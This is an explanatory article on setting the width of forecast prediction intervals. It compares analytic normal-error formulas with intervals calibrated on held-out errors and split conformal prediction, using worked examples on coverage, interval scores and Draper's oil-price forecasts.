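# Setting the width of prediction intervals: calibration on past errors and simulated data compared with analytic formulas

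## What an 80 percent prediction interval promises and how to check it

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a single future value with a stated probability. A shop that expects to sell 50 coats next week might give 47 to 53 as its 80 percent interval. The range matters because the shop loses money if it orders too many coats or too few. Chatfield (1998) uses the same dilemma in *Prediction Intervals* to explain why a single number is rarely enough for planning.

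Forecasters set the width of a prediction interval in two main ways. For an analytic interval, they calculate the width from a formula derived from a model of the data, usually one with normally distributed errors. For a calibrated interval, they measure how far forecasts missed on past or simulated data, then adjust the width until the interval contains the outcome as often as they say it does. The stated probability is often wrong. Chatfield reviewed the evidence and found that more than 5 percent of outcomes typically fell outside 95 percent intervals, especially when the width came from a formula.

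### Forecast, horizon and width

A point forecast is a single number, such as 50 coats. The horizon, h, is how many steps ahead the forecast looks, so in monthly data a forecast made in March for June has h = 3. A symmetric interval extends equally far above and below the point forecast, and that distance is its half-width. The interval from 47 to 53 has a half-width of 3 and a width of 6. The nominal coverage is the probability that the forecaster states, here 80 percent, and α is the share of misses that the forecaster allows, here 0.2.

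Some authors call a prediction interval a confidence interval. Chatfield reserves that name for a range around a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a long-run mean, and the two intervals can have very different widths. Suppose a café's daily sales vary independently and normally around a constant mean, with a known standard deviation of 10 cups. In a normal distribution, 80 percent of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. After 100 days, the average of the observed sales has a standard error of 1 cup, so the 80 percent confidence interval for the mean has a half-width of 1.3 cups. The prediction interval for tomorrow's sales must also allow for their variation around the mean, so its half-width is 1.28 × √(10² + 1²), or 12.9 cups. After 10,000 days, the confidence interval has a half-width of 0.13 cups and the prediction interval has a half-width of 12.8 cups.

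The stated probability also applies to one value at a time. If a forecast gives an 80 percent interval for each month of next year and the misses are independent, the chance that all twelve values fall inside their intervals is 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7 percent.

### Counting the hits

A forecaster can check 80 percent prediction intervals by issuing many of them and counting how many contain the outcome. That share, called the empirical coverage, should be close to 80 percent, but it can be too high or too low. According to *Evaluating a prediction interval*, an online tutorial, a poorly fitting model gives intervals that are too wide, while more complex methods tend towards overconfidence and give intervals that are too narrow.

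Counting how many outcomes fall inside the intervals is a fair check only if the model was not fitted to those outcomes. A residual is the gap between an observation and the fitted value from a model estimated on data that include it, while a held-out forecast error is the gap between an outcome and a forecast made without using it. Residuals are usually smaller because the model was adjusted to fit those observations, so coverage counted on the fitted data usually overstates the coverage a user will get.

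Even a fair count is noisy. Each correct 80 percent interval is like the toss of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. With n independent forecasts, the standard error of the measured share is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n),

which is 4 percentage points for 100 forecasts and 1 point for 1,600. A measured coverage of 74 percent over 100 forecasts is therefore weak evidence of a fault, at one and a half standard errors below the target. The same 74 percent over 1,600 forecasts is six standard errors below it, and the intervals are too narrow. A monthly series supplies 100 one-step forecasts in a little over eight years and 1,600 in 133 years, so anyone who wants to tell 80 percent from 78 has to pool many series or use data that arrive faster.

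The formula assumes that hits are independent. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard condition for correct one-step intervals, which is that hits are independent and each occurs with the nominal probability. The condition is weaker for forecasts h steps ahead, where hits fewer than h steps apart may depend on one another. For example, a shock in May can make the three-month-ahead forecasts for May, June and July all miss, because the forecaster issued them before the shock. Misses then come in runs, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

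### Average coverage and coverage in a given state

Suppose a series has two calm periods for every volatile one, and a forecaster uses the same interval width throughout. Over 300 periods, the intervals contain 190 of the 200 calm outcomes (95 percent) and 50 of the 100 volatile ones. The total is 240 out of 300, or exactly 80 percent. The forecaster's statement is true on average, but the intervals miss half the outcomes in volatile periods, when a user most needs the range.

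Marginal coverage is averaged over all cases, while conditional coverage is measured within a given kind of case or a given state of the series. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 percent of all patients but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for more than 95 percent of older patients.

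No usable method guarantees 80 percent coverage in every state, whatever process produces the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous variable. This is because a finite sample can never rule out a sudden jump in the data at exactly the point where the next forecast falls.

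They then try a weaker guarantee, which applies only to groups that make up at least some minimum share of cases. If that minimum is a tenth, a crude solution is to give everyone a 98 percent interval. The intervals then miss at most 2 percent of all cases, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth, that group would still have 80 percent coverage. With normal errors, each interval is 1.8 times as wide as an 80 percent interval. Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, essentially no method does better. A forecaster can do better by naming a limited class of groups in advance or by assuming something about how volatility behaves.

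Naming groups in advance also makes it possible to check coverage within each group, but the estimates are noisier because each group has fewer forecasts. In the example, only about 33 of the 100 forecasts fall in volatile periods, so if true coverage there is 80 percent, the measured coverage has a standard error of 7 points. A drop to 50 percent would be clear with that much noise, but a drop to 70 percent could easily be mistaken for chance.

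In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) complained that most of the literature tested only marginal coverage, as if the variance of the errors were constant even when it plainly was not. A forecaster can see a sign of changing variance in the order of the misses, without knowing which periods were volatile. In the example, 50 of the 60 misses fall in volatile periods. If each state usually lasts a long time, a miss is a sign that the series is in its volatile state, and the chance of another miss next period is about 42 percent instead of 20. Correct intervals would be narrow in calm periods and wide in volatile ones, and a miss would not change the chance of another in the next period.

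### Why coverage needs a second measure

Empirical coverage is easy to fake. A forecaster who issues an absurdly wide interval four times out of five and a zero-width interval the fifth time will cover about 80 percent of outcomes. If the forecaster assigns the zero-width intervals at random, coverage will be 80 percent in both calm and volatile periods, so the conditional check won't detect this either.

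Measuring average width exposes this crude version, but *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a subtler one can do well on both coverage and average width. In its example, 60 percent of patients recover within 4 years and 80 percent within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Bob's coverage is 0.75 × 80 percent, or 60 percent, the same as Alice's, and his average width is 3.75 years against her 4. His method therefore scores better on the two usual measures, although no patient would want it.

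The trick reduces average width when the last few percentage points of coverage add little width. Min and colleagues tried it at 90 percent coverage on ten real datasets, after adding a bias to the data to imitate misspecification, a mismatch between the forecasting model and the process behind the data. Coverage barely moved, and average width fell on nine of the ten datasets, by between almost nothing and about 5 percent. They also prove that the trick always increases average width when the error scores that set the width are normally distributed, because each further point of coverage then adds too much width. The usual pair of measures, coverage and average width, therefore has a real but modest flaw.

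### The interval score

The interval score puts width and misses into one number. Its usual form goes back to a proposal by Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

- u − l, if y falls inside;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y falls below l;
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y falls above u.

A lower score is better. For an 80 percent interval, 2/α is 2/0.2 = 10, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds as much to the score as ten units of width. If the coat shop sells 54 coats, the outcome lies 1 unit outside an interval of width 6, and the score is 6 + 10 × 1 = 16. If it had sold 53, the score would have been 6. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) finds that most of the recent literature on such scores treats lower as better.

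With the factor 2/α, which equals 10 for an 80 percent interval, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the range they believe leaves a 10 percent chance of the outcome falling on each side. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a small amount. This always increases the width by that amount, but it reduces the penalty by ten times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the upper end. The two effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the upper end is exactly 10 percent. The same argument holds at the lower end.

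The calm and volatile series shows what this adds. If its errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 2.9 in volatile ones, the fixed interval has the 95 and 50 percent coverage given above. The table compares this interval with one that adapts to the state and with the crude trick, which here uses a half-width of 15 four times in five and zero otherwise. Its figures are long-run averages.

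| Interval | Coverage overall | Calm | Volatile | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed half-width, 1.96 | 80% | 95% | 50% | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive half-width, 1.28 or 3.72 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Huge or zero, at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 24.0 | 26.6 |

The fixed interval is the best of the three on marginal coverage and average width, but the adaptive one has a clearly better interval score, because the fixed interval's misses in volatile periods are large as well as frequent. Mixing intervals at random, as Bob does, doesn't improve the interval score, because for any outcome a constant interval whose ends are the averages of the random ends scores at least as well as the random intervals do on average.

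A score in coats can't be averaged with a score in tonnes of steel. The M4 competition, a forecasting contest on 100,000 time series, therefore used the mean scaled interval score. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020) gives the full definition. The scaled score divides the average interval score over the periods forecast by the average absolute error, over the series' own history, of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. For monthly data that is the value from the same month last year, and for yearly data it is the previous value. If the coat shop's intervals have an average score of 16 and the naive forecast missed by 4 coats on average, the scaled score is 4. The units cancel, but a series that barely moved in the past will have a tiny denominator and can dominate an average across series.

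### When width and coverage disagree

If two sets of intervals both have correct coverage, the usual advice is to prefer the narrower. In practice, both seldom do. If one forecaster's intervals have 78 percent coverage and a width of 5, and another's have 81 percent coverage and a width of 6, someone has to decide how much extra width to accept for each additional point of coverage.

A penalty that trades width against hits at a fixed rate works badly when outcomes vary widely. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of width, minus 1 for each hit. An interval of zero width has an expected penalty of zero. A correct 80 percent interval for a normal outcome has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 2.56 standard deviations, minus 0.8, which rises above zero once the standard deviation passes about 3.1. Beyond that, a forecaster who gives a single point and is always wrong gets a lower penalty than one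 who gives the correct interval. Askanazi and colleagues discuss this result as Casella's paradox.

The interval score avoids the paradox because its penalty grows with the distance of the miss, but it tends to be better for intervals that miss equally often on each side. Askanazi and colleagues construct an example with a strongly skewed outcome and a 75 percent target. The shortest interval with correct coverage has a width of 0.13, and all its misses fall on the high side, where the long tail is. Another interval has a width of 0.19 and covers only 70 percent, yet it gets the better score, 0.26 against 0.29.

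They conclude that forecasters might do better to publish whole probability distributions, for which good scores exist, instead of intervals. That seems too drastic when a user wants a range. Most of the difficulty goes away if everyone agrees beforehand that an 80 percent interval should leave 10 percent below and 10 percent above, because forecasters then aim for the same interval that the score is designed to favor. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as the normal, that interval is also the shortest one.

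## How analytic formulas set the width, and what breaks them

Most analytic intervals have the form

forecast ± z × standard deviation of the h-step forecast error.

The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution. It is 1.28 for an 80 percent interval, 1.96 for 95 percent and 2.58 for 99 percent. If the coat shop's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2.34 coats, the half-width at 80 percent is 1.28 × 2.34, or about 3 coats, and the interval runs from 47 to 53. The interval is centered on the point forecast, so its coverage is correct only if the forecasts are right on average. If they are on average half a standard deviation too high, an 80 percent interval covers only 75 percent of outcomes, and if they are a full standard deviation too high, it covers 60 percent.

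A forecaster can estimate the one-step standard deviation directly from the residuals. For longer horizons, the formula needs a model of how long the effect of each surprise lasts.

### From one step to h steps

A shock is the part of a new observation that nobody could have predicted from the past. If each shock has variance σ², the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead depends on σ² and on how much each of the h shocks after the forecast still affects the outcome.

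In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a shock, so every shock lasts in full. The h-step error is the sum of h independent shocks, and its variance is

hσ².

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and, after each observation, moves it by a fixed fraction λ of the latest forecast error. In the model for which this method is optimal, a fraction λ of each shock lasts forever and the rest disappears after one period. The last shock before the outcome therefore counts in full, and the h − 1 shocks before it count by λ each. The variance is

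[1 + (h − 1)λ²]σ².

With λ = 1, the method repeats the last value, and the formula becomes the one for a random walk. Chatfield thinks it is reasonable to use the smoothing formula even if nobody has checked which model fits best, as long as the one-step errors are uncorrelated and the series has no obvious trend or other pattern that needs modeling.

Both cases belong to a large family of linear models called ARIMA models. If ψ(j) is the fraction of a shock that remains after j periods, the variance for any of them is

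[1 + ψ(1)² + ψ(2)² + … + ψ(h − 1)²]σ²,

as Gu (2024), in *Forecasting*, derives. A simple member of the family is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous value plus a shock. If the multiple is 0.8, then 0.8 of a shock is left after one period and 0.64 after two. With σ = 1, the variance is 1 at one step, 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 at two steps and 1.64 + 0.41 = 2.05 at three. Taking square roots and multiplying by 1.28 gives half-widths of 1.28, 1.64 and 1.83. Old shocks fade, so the half-width never exceeds 2.14, however far ahead the forecast looks.

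The table gives the half-widths of 80 percent prediction intervals for four processes whose shocks all have a standard deviation of 1. In the last process, the changes from one period to the next follow the AR(1) above, so a rise tends to be followed by another.

| Process | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing model, λ = 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.83 | 2.06 |
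| Random walk | 1.28 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 3.14 |
| Changes follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 | 1.28 | 2.64 | 4.09 | 8.48 |

The four processes have the same one-step width, but six steps ahead the widest interval is more than five times as wide as the narrowest. A common shortcut multiplies the one-step width by the square root of h, whatever the model, which is correct only for the random walk. For the AR(1), the shortcut gives 1.28, 1.81 and 2.22 for the first three steps instead of 1.28, 1.64 and 1.83. At the sixth step, its "80 percent" interval covers 95 percent of outcomes for the AR(1) and 36 percent for the series with persistent changes. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) advises forecasters to avoid approximate formulas of this kind.

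Prediction intervals don't always widen with the horizon. When seasonal effects multiply the level of a series instead of adding to it, the correct interval tends to be wider near a seasonal peak. If a series peaks in December, the interval for next December can be wider than the one for the following March.

### Errors that are not normal

Even with the right variance, the multiplier z is correct only if the forecast errors are normal. Chatfield lists non-normal errors among five possible reasons why analytic intervals tend to be too narrow. The others are estimated parameters, a wrong model, inputs that the forecaster also has to predict, and a process that changes.

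A long series does not make forecast errors normal. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each one, which is why normal confidence intervals for a mean work well. But a forecast error is not an average of the past data. Wolf and Wunderli (2012), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, illustrate this with an AR(1). As the series gets longer, the estimated coefficients approach their true values and their contribution to the error shrinks to zero. The one-step error is then just the next shock, with whatever shape and variance shocks have in that series.

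Forecast errors are somewhat closer to normal at longer horizons, because each error adds up several shocks. In a random walk all the shocks count equally, so the sum becomes more normal as h grows. In the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, only the last few shocks matter much. If single shocks have a skewness of 2, which is strongly lopsided, the skewness of the AR(1) forecast error levels off at about 0.9 as h grows.

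The effect on coverage can go either way. Suppose that the shocks follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on the high side, and that the forecaster subtracts its mean so that the errors average zero. Let E be an exponential variable with mean 1 and variance 1. The forecast error is E − 1, and the normal interval runs from −z to z. E is never negative, so the error is never below −1, and for any z above 1 no outcome can fall below the interval. An outcome falls above it when E exceeds 1 + z, which has probability e^−(1 + z). The coverage is therefore

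1 − e^−(1 + z).

For the nominal 80 percent interval, z is 1.282 and the coverage is 1 − e^−2.282, or 89.8 percent. The coverage is 1 − e^−2.960, or 94.8 percent, for the 95 percent interval and 1 − e^−3.576, or 97.2 percent, for the 99 percent interval. So the same wrong assumption makes the 80 percent interval too wide, the 95 percent interval almost right and the 99 percent interval too narrow.

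A second problem, which the total doesn't show, is that every miss is on the high side. Above the 80 percent interval lie 10.2 percent of outcomes, close to the intended 10 percent, but none can fall below it because its lower end is below the lowest possible value. An interval with 10 percent of outcomes on each side would run from −0.89 to 1.30 instead of −1.28 to 1.28, and would be 14 percent narrower.

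Symmetric errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, show the same pattern. If the errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1, normal intervals cover about 84, 95 and 98 percent at nominal levels of 80, 95 and 99. Rare large errors inflate the standard deviation, which makes the 80 percent interval too wide. The shape of the errors is therefore a good explanation for intervals that are too narrow at the 99 percent level, but a poor one at 80 percent.

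### Estimated parameters

The variance formulas treat the coefficients as known, but the forecaster estimates them from the data. The formulas always leave out the uncertainty in those estimates, which makes the intervals too narrow.

How much too narrow the intervals are depends on the length of the series and the number of parameters. For a seasonal curve with three parameters fitted to n monthly observations, the textbook chapter *Forecasting* gives the correct variance as 1 + 3/n times the usual one. With the chapter's 12 years of monthly temperatures, the correction would widen a 95 percent half-width from 7.25°F to 7.33°F, a negligible change. Chatfield concludes that the effect is usually small compared with other sources of error, although it could matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and for long horizons.

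Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, found a larger effect in simulations of the additive Holt–Winters model, which has a level, a trend and seasonal terms. The errors were normal and the model was correct, so estimation was the main possible source of error. The formula's average coverage was 68 percent of the nominal level with 16 quarters of data and 92 percent with 72 quarters. Coverage also fell with the horizon, from 88 percent of nominal one quarter ahead to 78 percent eight quarters ahead. For a seasonal model fitted to a short series, the formula therefore leaves out too much uncertainty to ignore, and simulation can account for much of it.

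### The wrong model

A wrong model can make intervals too wide or too narrow, because it changes the residuals that set the width. In the examples in R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019), leaving out a real seasonal pattern makes the residuals larger, while adding a trend that isn't there fits some of the noise and makes them smaller. *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, likewise says that economic models can overstate uncertainty because they use too little information.

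A model that omits a pattern, such as seasonality, may still produce one-step intervals that cover about the right share of outcomes on average. The omitted pattern remains in the residuals and so increases the estimated standard deviation, which makes the intervals wider than a better model would need. This protection weakens at longer horizons. Lee and Scholtes (2013) point out in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* that the formula builds its longer widths from one-step errors and the properties of the model. It does not use the errors observed at longer horizons to correct those widths.

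The assumption that most affects the width is often whether the series returns to a stable mean. Chatfield describes two models that fitted the same data about equally well. One assumed a stable mean and gave much narrower intervals than the other, which allowed the series to wander. The wider intervals were more realistic because of a large rise near the end of the data. If a series is actually a random walk but the forecaster uses the AR(1) half-widths from the table above, an 80 percent interval covers at most 60 percent of outcomes six steps ahead and at most 50 percent ten steps ahead. Estimation error in the coefficients of either model would change the widths far less.

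Searching for a good model adds error, because the chosen model fits past data partly by luck. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) reports a simulation by Adams that tested 114 strategies for building a regression on data in which the outcome had no relation to any predictor. The p-value should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables by either of two standard methods. Most analysts would take a p-value that low as strong evidence of a real relationship.

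Intervals based on a model's errors on the data used to fit it can be much too narrow. Chatfield cites work with Faraway on neural networks fitted to a well-known airline series, where the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better but forecast worse. If the errors are normal, an 80 percent interval half as wide as it should be covers 48 percent of outcomes.

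### Draper's oil-price example

One way to count model uncertainty is to use several models and give each a probability. The variance of the forecast error then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance of the forecasts between them.

Suppose two equally likely models forecast 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within the models is 100 and the variance between them is also 100, so the combined standard deviation is 14.1. A forecaster who picks one model and uses its formula leaves out the variance between the models.

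Draper applied this idea to forecasts that the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University made in 1980. A group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. The group's report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, under which the models' forecasts of the 1986 oil price averaged about $39 a barrel. The differences between the models implied a 90 percent range of about $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies had meanwhile invested $500 billion based on forecasts like this.

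Draper then gave each of the twelve scenarios a probability, with 0.32 for the reference scenario, and added the uncertainty that would remain even if both the scenario and the model were right. The variance of the combined forecast was 895. Differences between scenarios contributed 354, differences between models 363, and the remaining uncertainty within each model 178. A formula normally counts only this last part, a fifth of the total. An interval based on it alone would be less than half as wide as one based on the full variance.

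The one-fifth figure depends on a standard deviation that Draper assumed, equal to 25 percent of each forecast, because the Forum had not estimated any uncertainty within its models. Draper considered values from 5 to 30 percent, which would give shares from 1 to 26 percent. The part between scenarios also depends on the probabilities used, although Draper found similar results with quite different ones. In all these cases, model and scenario choice mattered far more than the noise within a model.

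Even the wider distribution would not have prepared anyone very well for $13, because its central 90 percent ran from $20 to $92 and it put only about a 1 percent chance on a price below $14. Most of the extra width was at high prices, because two of the scenarios included a sudden drop in OPEC production that pushed prices up. Draper still argues that decision-makers would have hedged more if they had seen the wider range, since it made $13 unlikely but still possible.

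### Inputs that need forecasts of their own

Many models predict one variable from others. Suppose a café's iced coffee sales rise by 4 cups for each degree of temperature, with a standard deviation of 10 cups around that line. If the café knew tomorrow's temperature, the 80 percent half-width would be 12.8 cups. But it has only a weather forecast. If that forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees, they add a second source of error in sales, with a standard deviation of 4 × 2.5 = 10 cups. If the two sources are independent, their variances sum to 200, and the correct half-width is 18.1 cups. An interval with the 12.8-cup half-width would cover 64 percent of outcomes instead of 80 percent.

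When the input errors are independent of the others, leaving them out always makes the interval too narrow. How much too narrow depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the input and how hard the input is to predict. Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that intervals from regression and other causal models are especially likely to be too narrow. Uncertain inputs also help explain why a model with several variables need not forecast better than one that uses only the series' own past, a result that Chatfield says many people find surprising.

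### A process that changes

freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) separates the doubt about whether a model was right for the past from the doubt about whether it will go on being right. No amount of historical fit can remove the second doubt. Chatfield's examples are the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf War of 1990, each of which suddenly changed many economic series.

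This error can be arbitrarily large. If the standard deviation of the shocks doubles, the coverage of an 80 percent interval falls to 48 percent. If the level of the series jumps by several standard deviations, coverage can fall almost to zero until the forecasts catch up. Intervals can also be too wide, as when a forecaster uses data from a turbulent decade to plan for a quiet one. If the standard deviation halves, an 80 percent interval covers 99 percent of outcomes.

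In practice, the problems that make intervals too narrow usually outweigh those that make them too wide. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that nominal 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing models covered between 71 and 87 percent of new observations. If the forecast errors were normal and centered on zero, their standard deviation must have been between 1.3 and 1.9 times what the formulas gave. The shape of the errors is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because 95 percent intervals were still almost exactly right with both the exponential and the heavy-tailed errors above.

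### Repairs that keep the formula

Some of these faults have simple repairs. If the standard deviation was estimated from a short series, the usual repair is to replace z with the corresponding value from a t distribution, which is larger. For a series with a constant mean, the 80 percent multiplier rises from 1.28 to 1.38 with 10 observations and to 1.33 with 20. Chatfield notes that using t has no general theoretical basis for time series and makes little difference beyond about 20 observations.

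The standard fix for skewed errors is to take logarithms of the data. This suits series such as sales or prices, which can't fall below zero and tend to vary by percentages. Suppose a model for the logarithm of sales gives a forecast equivalent to 50 coats, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 80 percent interval on the log scale is the forecast ± 0.256. Converted back to coats, it runs from 38.7 to 64.6, about 11 coats below the forecast and 15 above. The coverage stays at 80 percent because the conversion keeps values in the same order, so any outcome inside one interval is inside the other. The converted point forecast of 50 is the median of the distribution rather than the mean, which is about 51.

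If the errors have heavy tails, the forecaster can take the multiplier from a heavy-tailed distribution. With the rescaled t distribution used above, the multiplier falls from 1.28 to 1.14 for an 80 percent interval and rises from 2.58 to 3.12 for a 99 percent interval. These values apply to one-step forecasts. Further ahead, the error is a weighted sum of several shocks, so its distribution is closer to normal.

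All three repairs change the multiplier or the scale but not the model, so they would have done little for the oil forecasts or for the airline networks whose errors doubled on new data.

### Chatfield's case for the formula

After listing these problems, Chatfield still generally prefers a normal formula when one is available, mainly because it is simpler. Other methods may give somewhat better coverage, but Chatfield considers them much more complicated and not necessarily worth the effort. The most serious failures usually come from a sudden change in the process, when no method is likely to work.

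The recommendation requires the forecaster to check that the residuals are roughly normal and uncorrelated, and to tell users that the interval assumes a future like the past. Chatfield also suggests using 90 or perhaps 80 percent intervals, because the normal assumption is least reliable in the tails. The calculations for exponential and heavy-tailed errors only partly support this suggestion. An 80 percent interval avoids the shortage of coverage found at 99 percent, but it can easily be too wide.

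Formulas also help when data are scarce or conditions are new. The Reserve Bank of Australia's paper notes that a model can give an interval when there is no record of past errors, as with a new variable, a longer horizon or a new forecasting technique. Someone forecasting five years ahead from 15 annual observations has few past errors to calibrate on.

The argument from simplicity is much weaker now that computers can refit most models hundreds of times in seconds. The argument from sudden change is still good, but it covers only one of the five reasons on Chatfield's own list. An overfitted model gives intervals that are too narrow even when the process does not change, and a forecaster can discover this by testing the model on unseen data.

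## Setting the width from held-out forecast errors

Residuals are usually smaller than forecast errors, partly because fitting moves the model towards the observations, noise included. Fitting also leaves the model slightly away from the truth, so errors on new data come out larger than the noise. For a linear regression with n observations, p coefficients and independent errors of variance σ², the average squared residual is

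(1 − p/n)σ²,

while the average squared error on new outcomes at the same predictor values is

(1 + p/n)σ².

When a linear regression fits 5 coefficients to 20 observations by least squares, the expected mean squared error is 0.75σ² on the fitted data and 1.25σ² on new outcomes at the same inputs, where σ² is the noise variance. If the errors are normal and a forecaster uses the root mean square of the residuals as the standard deviation, an interval meant to cover 80 percent of new outcomes covers about 68 percent.

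Regression formulas can correct for both effects because p is a simple count, but a neural network, or a model chosen after trying many others, has no such count. Faraway and Chatfield had to hold out some data to discover that the airline networks' errors roughly doubled on new data.

The same gap appears with much simpler methods. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compares fitting and forecasting on 1,001 series from a forecasting contest held in 1982. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during fitting, but much higher in forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

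Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured the shortfall on 111 of these series. Gardner calculated the standard deviation of the fitted errors separately at each horizon, so the widths did not depend on a formula for how errors grow with the horizon. The 90 percent intervals, calculated assuming normal errors, still contained only 72.9 percent of later observations. If the later errors were normal and centered on zero, their standard deviation was about one and a half times that of the fitted errors.

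Gardner used a larger multiplier, based on Chebyshev's inequality. At most 1/k² of any distribution with finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, so a 90 percent interval uses a k of √10, or about 3.16, instead of the 1.645 for a normal distribution. The intervals became almost twice as wide and covered 90.8 percent of later observations. Coverage was this close to 90 percent because an overly large multiplier offset a standard deviation that was too small. With normal errors and the right standard deviation, the same multiplier would cover 99.8 percent. On series with fewer than 20 fitted observations, Gardner's intervals covered only 71.8 percent. A forecaster can avoid relying on this offset by measuring errors on data not used to fit the model.

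### Forecasting the past

Williams and Goodman proposed a way to do this in 1971. The forecaster goes back to an early point in the series, pretends not to know what came next, and makes the forecasts that the method would have made then. For a monthly series with 120 observations, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fit the model to months 1 to 60.
2. Forecast months 61 to 72, which gives one forecast for each horizon from 1 to 12.
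3. Subtract each forecast from the actual value and file the error under its horizon.
4. Move the starting point forward by a month, refit the model, and forecast again. Continue to the end of the data.
5. For each horizon, sort the errors and find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 10 percent. Add both to the current forecast to get the ends of an 80 percent interval.

If the two cut-off values for three-month-ahead errors are −8 and 12, and the current three-month forecast is 200, the interval runs from 192 to 212. The one-month horizon has 60 errors and the twelve-month horizon has 49, because the last eleven starting points have no actual value twelve months later.

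The width at each horizon comes from errors at that horizon, so the forecaster does not have to work out how long a shock lasts. Estimation error, a wrong model and non-normal shocks all affect the recorded errors and therefore the width. The refitting has to repeat everything the forecaster does to the data, including any choice between models. If the forecaster chose the model after looking at all 120 months, the later months have already influenced the forecasts and the errors will be too small.

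Williams and Goodman tried the method on monthly counts of business telephone lines. According to Chatfield, the forecast errors looked more like a gamma distribution, which is skewed, than a normal one. The method takes its cut-off values directly from the sorted errors, so it needed no assumption about their shape, and the results were promising. Hardly anyone else adopted the method, however. Gardner, who knew of no published application by 1988, blamed the tedium of so much refitting, which is no longer much of an obstacle.

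Widths set this way can be erratic. Chatfield warns that standard deviations measured separately at each horizon are unreliable in short series and at long horizons, and may even fall from one horizon to the next. Chatfield suggests averaging them over neighboring horizons.

Williams and Goodman let the fitting data grow by one observation at each step. Early errors therefore come from models fitted to less data than the current one and tend to be somewhat larger. Lee and Scholtes instead use a fixed-length window that drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. This discards data, but every recorded error comes from the same forecasting rule. Lee and Scholtes prove that, as the series grows, the average coverage approaches the nominal level even if the model is wrong. The point forecasts can also come from human judgment. The proof requires the process to be stationary, meaning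 that its statistical behavior does not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long stretch of data eventually shows all of that behavior. A series with a trend therefore needs differencing or some other treatment first.

### Choosing which error to use

The proof by Lee and Scholtes is about very long series. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as a sample of patients or houses, a small change to the way the cut-off value is chosen gives a guarantee for any number of errors. The method is called split conformal prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, split the data at random into two halves, fit a model to one half, and use the absolute errors on the other half as the calibration set. If the calibration set has n absolute errors, the half-width of an 80 percent interval is the error of rank

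(n + 1) × 0.8, rounded up,

counting from the smallest.

Suppose n = 19 and the sorted absolute errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.8, 4.9 and 7.5. The rank is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the 16th value is 3.1, so the interval is the forecast ± 3.1.

A forecaster could instead put the same held-out errors into the normal formula. Their root mean square is 2.71, and 1.28 times that is 3.48. Both calculations use the same errors, so the difference between 3.1 and 3.48 comes only from assuming that the errors are normal. The table repeats the comparison at other levels.

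| Nominal coverage | Rank of the error used | Calibrated half-width | Normal half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10th | 1.6 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 16th | 3.1 | 3.48 |
| 90% | 18th | 4.9 | 4.46 |
| 95% | 19th | 7.5 | 5.31 |
| 99% | none large enough | infinite | 6.98 |

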